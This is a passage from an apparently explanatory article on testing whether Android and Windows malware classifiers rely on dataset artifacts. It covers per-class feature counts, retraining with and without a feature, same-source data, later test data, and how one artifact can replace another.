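| Count the feature in each class, separately for each source | Whether its frequency depends on the source or the class | Whether the classifier uses it |
| Explain the verdict with a second baseline | Whether its importance depends on the comparison | Whether it is an artifact |
| Retrain without the feature | Whether the classifier needs it | Whether it was an artifact or real evidence |
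| Take both classes from the same source | How much accuracy depended on the source | Which features carried that information |
| Test on later data | Whether the classifier still works | Whether an artifact or new malware caused any decline |

The easiest test is to count how often a feature appears in each class. For the INTERNET permission, this means comparing malware and benign apps from the same store and year. If the permission is equally common in both classes within each store but not in the whole collection, the stores explain the difference. One would also have to count combinations of features, because of cases like the one with SEND_SMS.

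A second baseline, preferably a set of malicious apps, would show whether INTERNET still matters when the app isn't compared with an empty one. One can also adapt Adebayo and colleagues' check by adding a feature to detected malware and counting how many verdicts change. But testing one feature at a time can miss reliance that is spread over many features. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, adding the login call alone changed few verdicts, while adding two dozen common benign features together hid half of the malware.

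Retraining is most informative with two test sets, one from the original collection and one that resembles the programs people will check. For example, if removing a feature lowers accuracy from 97% to 93% on the original collection but raises it from 80% to 84% on the other set, the feature was probably an artifact. If accuracy falls on both, the feature probably carried real evidence. If it changes on neither, the classifier did not need the feature, perhaps because other features replaced it. Networks differ after every training run, so the comparison needs several trained with the feature and several trained without it.

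Using the same source for both classes, as Gwak and colleagues did when they re-recorded their scripts, addresses the cause and not just one feature. But it can also remove real evidence, for example if one app store has more malware than another.

Later data provide the most realistic test, but performance can drop for several reasons. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which the F-measure of detectors fell from up to 0.98 to 0.30 when they were trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. Artifacts may have caused part of this drop, and changes in malware another part. Counting the suspected feature in the newer apps helps tell these causes apart, because an artifact's likelihood ratio should be near 1 there. But the ratio of real evidence can also approach 1 if attackers have since copied the feature.

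### Why removing one artifact may expose the next

Training favors any feature that reduces the average error, regardless of why it does. If several features carry the same information and researchers remove one, a classifier can use another instead. Mohammed and Zhang's data contain many such substitutes. The features below come from their mixture in which 80% of the benign programs were packed. The last column, calculated here from their counts, shows the accuracy of calling a program benign if it has the feature and malicious if it doesn't.

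| Feature | Benign programs with it | Malware with it | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text "://www" | 72.3% | 9.2% | 81.6% |
| A byte sequence from certificates | 65.7% | 3.5% | 81.1% |
| The letters "fin" in two-byte text | 62.7% | 7.4% | 77.7% |
| The bytes ff ff 85 c0 10 | 54.5% | 3.5% | 75.5% |

Deleting the certificate sequence would leave "://www", which works about as well on its own. Some of the web addresses containing "://www" may be inside certificates, so one could delete everything related to certificates. The letters "fin" would probably remain, because Mohammed and Zhang link such text to resources and version information. The classifier's accuracy might hardly change, so measuring it would not reveal that one suspicious feature had replaced another. In all six of Mohammed and Zhang's mixtures, accuracy stayed above 90%.

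If the malware and benign programs come from different sources, deleting features one by one cannot stop the classifier from relying on the source, since any remaining trace of it will help separate the classes. One way to check for such traces is to train a second classifier to tell the sources of benign programs apart using only the remaining features. If it succeeds, the original classifier could still learn to recognise the source.

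Balancing a property across the two classes removes the artifacts that depend on that property, but leaves the others. When Mohammed and Zhang balanced packing, the certificate bytes remained useful to the classifier. A further experiment could use equal shares of signed programs in both classes. But if signed programs are more likely to be benign where people use the classifier, this would remove useful evidence. Testing on programs from that setting can show whether to balance signed programs.
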